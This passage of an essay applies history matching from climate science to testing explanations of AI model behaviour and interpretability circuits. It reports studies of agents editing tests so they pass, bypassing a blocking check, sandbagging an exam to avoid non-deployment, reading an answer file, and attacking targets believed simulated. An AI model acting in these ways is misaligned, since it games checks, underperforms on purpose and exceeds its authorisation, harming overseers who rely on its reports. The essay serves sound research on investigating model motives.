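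They also listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that a person was simulated because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A real programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. All the invalid justifications the investigators found pointed towards a simulation. Random confusion should have produced errors in both directions, so this one-sidedness is better evidence of bias than any single bad argument.

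When a model is questioned afterwards, the wording of the question can influence the answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it did not. The second question may have prompted the model to reason more carefully, or may have signalled which answer the researchers expected. AISI's results also varied with the question. Six of seven models often attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would cause real harm. When the investigators asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in three models.

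Internal measurements don't rely on what the model says. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's activations into short passages of text. At 234 points, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, but at 44 of them (19%) the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the translations can be false, and the 19% would mean little if the tool indicated "real" about as often when a model was correctly describing a simulation. That comparison would serve the same purpose as the dummy parameters in the oil reservoir case.

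The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model may have been writing an argument for continuing and the tool may just have been describing that text. For the research model, the researchers did compare two groups of answers. They found such signals in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not touch real targets and then carried on, and no reliable signal in answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, if the second group was the 15 remaining answers to that question, a tool that produced false signals at the same rate would have found none there about half the time. Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive, which seems right.

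*Why Did My Model Do That?* considers careful changes to the prompt or setting the most effective way to test a proposed motive, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. For instance, a notice forbidding access tells a model that it lacks permission, but may also make the scene look more like a test of its conduct. The report therefore recommends combining methods whose errors are unrelated. Anthropic's methods only partly meet that standard. The company used language models to classify the reasoning, the follow-up answers and the actions in the reruns, and could not check all their judgements by hand. A misunderstanding shared by those models could have made several lines of evidence appear to agree.

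## Applying history matching to claims about mechanism and motive

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision. Developers usually check its code with tests, which are short programs that compare the code's results with the right ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, points out that an agent can pass by editing the test files instead of solving the problem. The agent might do this because it misunderstood its instructions or because it wants the tests to pass by any means, and the remedy depends on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, suggests that a confused model needs only a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them. A model deliberately evading oversight would find a way around the filter.

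The methods of the older fields suggest a procedure for such a case:

1. Name the quantity that the decision depends on.
2. Before looking at any results, decide how far a prediction may miss and still be acceptable.
3. List rival accounts, including dull ones, and write down what each predicts for every planned test.
4. Run the tests and rule out the accounts that miss by too much, instead of adopting the one that comes closest.
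5. When judging a miss, allow for discrepancy, because even a good account leaves things out.
6. Work out what each surviving account implies for the quantity named at the start.
7. If the survivors disagree about that quantity, find a test on which their predictions differ.

Some AI researchers already do parts of this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small neural networks, set numerical pass marks before the analysis, so any claim that missed its mark failed and nobody could quietly replace it with a weaker one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they had registered this in advance.

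Researchers often don't list rival explanations for a model's behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model followed an instruction to write positive comments about a company's electric vehicle research and later did not mention the instruction. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but they had not ruled out the possibility that the model saw nothing wrong with the request.

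### An invented example

Suppose a company notices that its coding agent edits the tests in about 30% of ordinary tasks. It wants to know how often the agent would silence an alarm that reports faults in a live system. Trying this on the real system would be dangerous, and the agent might recognise a simulation. The company considers three explanations for the edits. The agent may misread its instructions and think that changing the tests is part of the job. It may want the tests to pass. Or it may prefer less work, and editing the tests is easier than repairing the code.

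Every account predicts 30% on ordinary tasks, so the company adds a version with an explicit ban on editing tests, and another in which editing them takes more work than repairing the code. It writes down the predictions and runs each version 100 times:

| | Ordinary tasks | Explicit ban | Editing tests takes more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading predicts | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Wanting tests to pass predicts | 30% | 30% | 30% |
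| Preferring less work predicts | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Observed | 28% | 27% | 31% |

The company then calculates the implausibility of each account, as the climate scientists did for each parameter set. It can run the agent itself, so it needs no emulator, and the uncertainty comes only from the discrepancy and the limited number of trials. If the agent edits the tests in a share p of n trials, chance contributes a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.44 percentage points for 27% of 100 trials. With a discrepancy of 5 points, the implausibility of misreading under the ban is

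I = |27 − 2| / √(5² + 4.44²) = 3.7

Preferring less work scores 3.8 on the version where editing takes more work. Both exceed the usual cut-off of 3. The only account left is wanting the tests to pass, which never scores above 0.5.

With a discrepancy of 10 points, however, the same two scores fall to 2.3 and 2.4, and the company can't rule out any of the accounts. More trials wouldn't help, because even an unlimited number with the same results would raise the scores only to 2.5 and 2.6. The verdict changes at a discrepancy of about 7 points. If the company reports that figure, a reader who would allow a larger discrepancy can see that the conclusion no longer follows.

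### Setting the discrepancy

One way to choose the allowance is to measure how much the agent's behaviour changes for reasons that none of the accounts mention. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 invented scenarios, varying 12 features, including the date and the name of the tags around the model's written reasoning. If changing the date moved the rate of test editing by 8 points, an allowance of 5 would be too small for any account that ignores dates. Such measurements give only a minimum allowance, since the accounts may also be wrong in more important ways.

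Six of the 12 features, such as a threat to replace the model, affect what it could gain by misbehaving, and the other six, such as irrelevant filler text, do not. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well, although the researchers say the division is a judgement call. An account based only on what the model could gain would therefore need a large allowance for discrepancy.

The choice of scale can also affect which explanations are ruled out. Järviniemi and colleagues measure changes in odds, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. In the invented example, misreading and preferring less work are off by almost the same number of percentage points, but in odds misreading is off by a factor of 18 and preferring less work by a factor of about 8.5. A company that set its discrepancy in odds could therefore rule out misreading and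 keep the other explanation.

### Accounts that nobody listed

Even with the smaller discrepancy, the company has not shown that its agent wants the tests to pass. The agent may have learned to update the tests whenever it changes code, as programmers often do, and the ban may not break the habit. That explanation also predicts 30% in every version, so the company can't rule out either one. But the two explanations differ on what the company needs to predict, which is whether the agent would silence the alarm. An agent with the habit would leave the alarm alone because it isn't a test file, while an agent that wants every check on its work to succeed might silence it.

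The company can separate the two explanations with tasks in which the repaired code already passes all the tests. An agent that only wants the tests to pass has no reason to edit them there, while an agent with a habit of editing tests should still do so about 30% of the time.

A mixture of motives could also fit the results. An agent that follows each of the original accounts a third of the time would edit the tests in about 21% of tasks under the ban and 22% when editing takes more work. With a discrepancy of 5 points, its highest implausibility is 1.4, which is too low to rule it out. So the company has ruled out misreading as the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

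Models do seem to act on mixtures of motives. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a test in which the language model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed this or raised concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the investigators removed several other reasons as well. Changing the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect while the stronger reasons were present, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once they were removed. Testing one motive at a time can therefore miss some motives, much as tuning HadCM3 one process at a time missed its better settings.

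### Testing a real agent for laziness

The preference for less work has a real counterpart in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, where Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for one kind of programming error and then save its work. The existing code was full of such errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, contrary to its instructions.

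If the model was avoiding work, it should have left the errors alone less often when there were fewer to fix, and it did. If it sincerely thought it should leave them alone, it should sometimes have advised this when the investigators described the situation as someone else's, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real disposition towards less effort.

The investigators then asked whether the model knew that its user would object. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, expecting it to prefer a narrow review if it had something to hide. The model showed no such preference in runs with a workaround. The investigators treat this as weak evidence, because the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or had some other reason not to hide anything. They recommend giving a failed prediction very little weight unless a control shows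 that the test would have worked.

That advice conflicts with history matching, in which one clear failure is enough to rule out an account. The advice is reasonable for a test that may not measure what it should, and a history matcher would allow such a test a larger discrepancy. But investigators who discount failures and give full credit to successes will never rule out their favourite account. They should decide how much to trust a test before seeing its result, and run the control first if they can.

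An explanation of a model's behavior has to fit earlier findings as well as the newest test. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied models that deliberately scored badly on an arithmetic exam after reading that high scorers would not be deployed. Clearer instructions reduced this behavior from 60.5% to 4.2% of runs for DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3, which suggested that the models had done it because they were confused. A critic objected that confusion could not explain all the earlier findings about o3, and the researchers agreed to withdraw a sentence implying that it could.

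Searching for a striking case can create a false result. Suppose an investigator threatens a model with replacement, sees no misbehaviour, and keeps rewording the scenario until the model misbehaves. The chosen wording probably worked partly by luck, so the rate of misbehaviour will tend to fall in the next version, whatever the investigator changes. If that version removes the threat, the fall will look like evidence of self-preservation. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their rewordings on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

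### One task and 15,840 analyses

The rivals to a claim about mechanism include the accounts that other competent analysts would have reached with the same tools. Mahale (2026) produced thousands of such accounts in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale wanted to know whether a circuit could provide that documentation. Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the familiar task of completing a sentence with the right name.

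Mahale tried every combination of options for seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to disable edges, how to score a circuit and how to word the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. One way of searching for circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561, fewer than half, returned a circuit that met the threshold. A program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread.

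The flip rate is the probability that two of these analyses, picked at random, give different statements. If n_c of the N analyses give statement c, it is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For ten analyses that split five, three and two, the flip rate F is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. Mahale's analyses had a flip rate of 0.73. The most common statement, supported by 41% of them, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, supported by 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if a large share of defensible analyses support it, and even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80%.

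No single choice explains all the disagreement. Even if every analyst scored circuits the same way, the flip rate would be 0.59. Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only their layers, pairs disagreed 27% of the time, against 38% for random selections of edges. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the computation happens. Circuits with at least 5,000 edges never disagreed, but neither did random selections of that size, so size alone could explain their agreement.

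The 73% also isn't a measure of equifinality, because many of the circuits fit badly. About a third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right answer about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Applying limits of acceptability would have eliminated them before anyone compared their layers. The figure shows how much trusting one analysis could mislead an unwary reader, which is what matters for a regulator, but it is weaker evidence of how many good explanations the network has.

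Mahale also considered whether the circuits might be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for word copying. Pairs of circuits were right on the same examples hardly more often than chance would predict, even at sizes where accuracy was about 95%. This is evidence against full interchangeability, but circuits that fail on a few different examples could still share most of a mechanism. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on another model had not yet been run.

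### Explanations as estimates

Interpretability researchers have begun to describe their work in statistical terms that fit this procedure well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simple stand-in for the network that should give the same answers to a chosen set of questions, such as what happens when a certain neuron is set to zero. The researcher chooses the questions and their relative importance, μ, the explanations to consider, E, and a measure of error, D. Each explanation e then has an average error

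L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

If exactly one explanation in E has the smallest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. If even the smallest error is large, no explanation in E is adequate, as when a simulator fits the observations poorly under every parameter set.

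Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They drew 100 new datasets at random from each original one, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three language models and three tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 56% on average. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also propose reporting a distribution over circuits, which would correspond to an ensemble.

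Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Instability may shrink with more data or a better search, whereas non-identifiability remains even with unlimited data. A stable circuit isn't necessarily the only one that fits, because a search that always breaks ties in the same way would return the same circuit every time, even if others fit equally well.

Better methods remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a search method whose results vary substantially less from sample to sample. But the paper also found that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. Two such circuits don't conflict if each is right about its own prompts, so an analyst has to state which prompts a claim covers before counting disagreements.

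These ideas are not yet normal practice. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its evidence to single out one explanation. They summarize this as "Validation is not identification." The statistical approach also has limits, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

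### Where AI researchers have the advantage

AI researchers can test an explanation more cheaply than hydrologists can. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that finds odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and measures what changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had apparently caused it. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2.

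Reading a network's internal values has so far helped less than rerunning it. Karvonen and colleagues asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with three tools for interpreting activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely how one affected the other. The experiment left out tools that change activations, because using them would have come close to running the test itself.

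An intervention can be easy to run and still give an ambiguous result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studied how models explain an answer after reading an expert's supposed opinion. Switching the opinion to another option changed both which option the expert favoured and whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the experiment couldn't separate the two. Investigators of a real incident also need the original transcript and files to rerun it, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that they may not have them.

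### What a list of motives lacks

History matching starts from a defined space of parameter sets, but nobody can draw motives at random from all the possible ones. The company that rejected two of its three accounts had not ruled out two-thirds of the possible explanations, and the third account may have survived only because the company considered so few. Even Mahale's large grid sampled methods of analysis rather than mechanisms, and only those methods available in one software library.

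Researchers could at least agree on a vocabulary for claims about circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests expressing every claim in terms of nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes, so that other laboratories can recompute the scores. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes comparing whole families of circuits that implement an interpretation, which would avoid counting trivial variants as rival explanations.

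Motives are harder to define because one part of a network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. A reader of *Why Did My Model Do That?* pointed to a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking read the file containing the answer. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when judging the same transcript as an outsider. The reader doubted that the model had one fixed motive. Investigators can reply, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* does, that a motive is just a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. On that definition, a proposed motive fails if it explains only one situation.

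Physical laws also limit a simulator's rival explanations. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) studies neural networks inside a simulator of the water and carbon cycles. Water evaporates from land through plants, from the soil and from wet leaves. Observations of the total can't determine the three shares, but the shares must add up to the total. No comparable law connects how often an agent edits tests with how often it would silence an alarm.

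History matching can work without physical laws. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) applies it to a policy simulator of many interacting agents, whose rules are not laws of physics. But that simulator still calculates what each parameter set implies, whereas in the invented example somebody had to judge that a misreading agent would edit the tests 2% of the time under a ban. A colleague who thinks that agents often overlook instructions might say 15%. The implausibility would then be 1.8, and misreading would not be ruled out. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that vague concepts are one reason researchers read too much into behaviour they call deception. A vague motive can fit almost any result because nobody can say exactly what it predicts.

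Measurement could replace some of this judgement. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests creating two AI models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and checking whether an investigation can tell them apart. The right answer would be known, as it was for the Imperial College engineers' invented oil field. The company could train one agent to misread instructions and another to avoid work, then measure how often each edits tests when told not to. However, an agent trained to have a motive may behave differently from one that acquired it by accident. Activation-reading tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model, but they did not help Karvonen and colleagues with naturally occurring behaviour.
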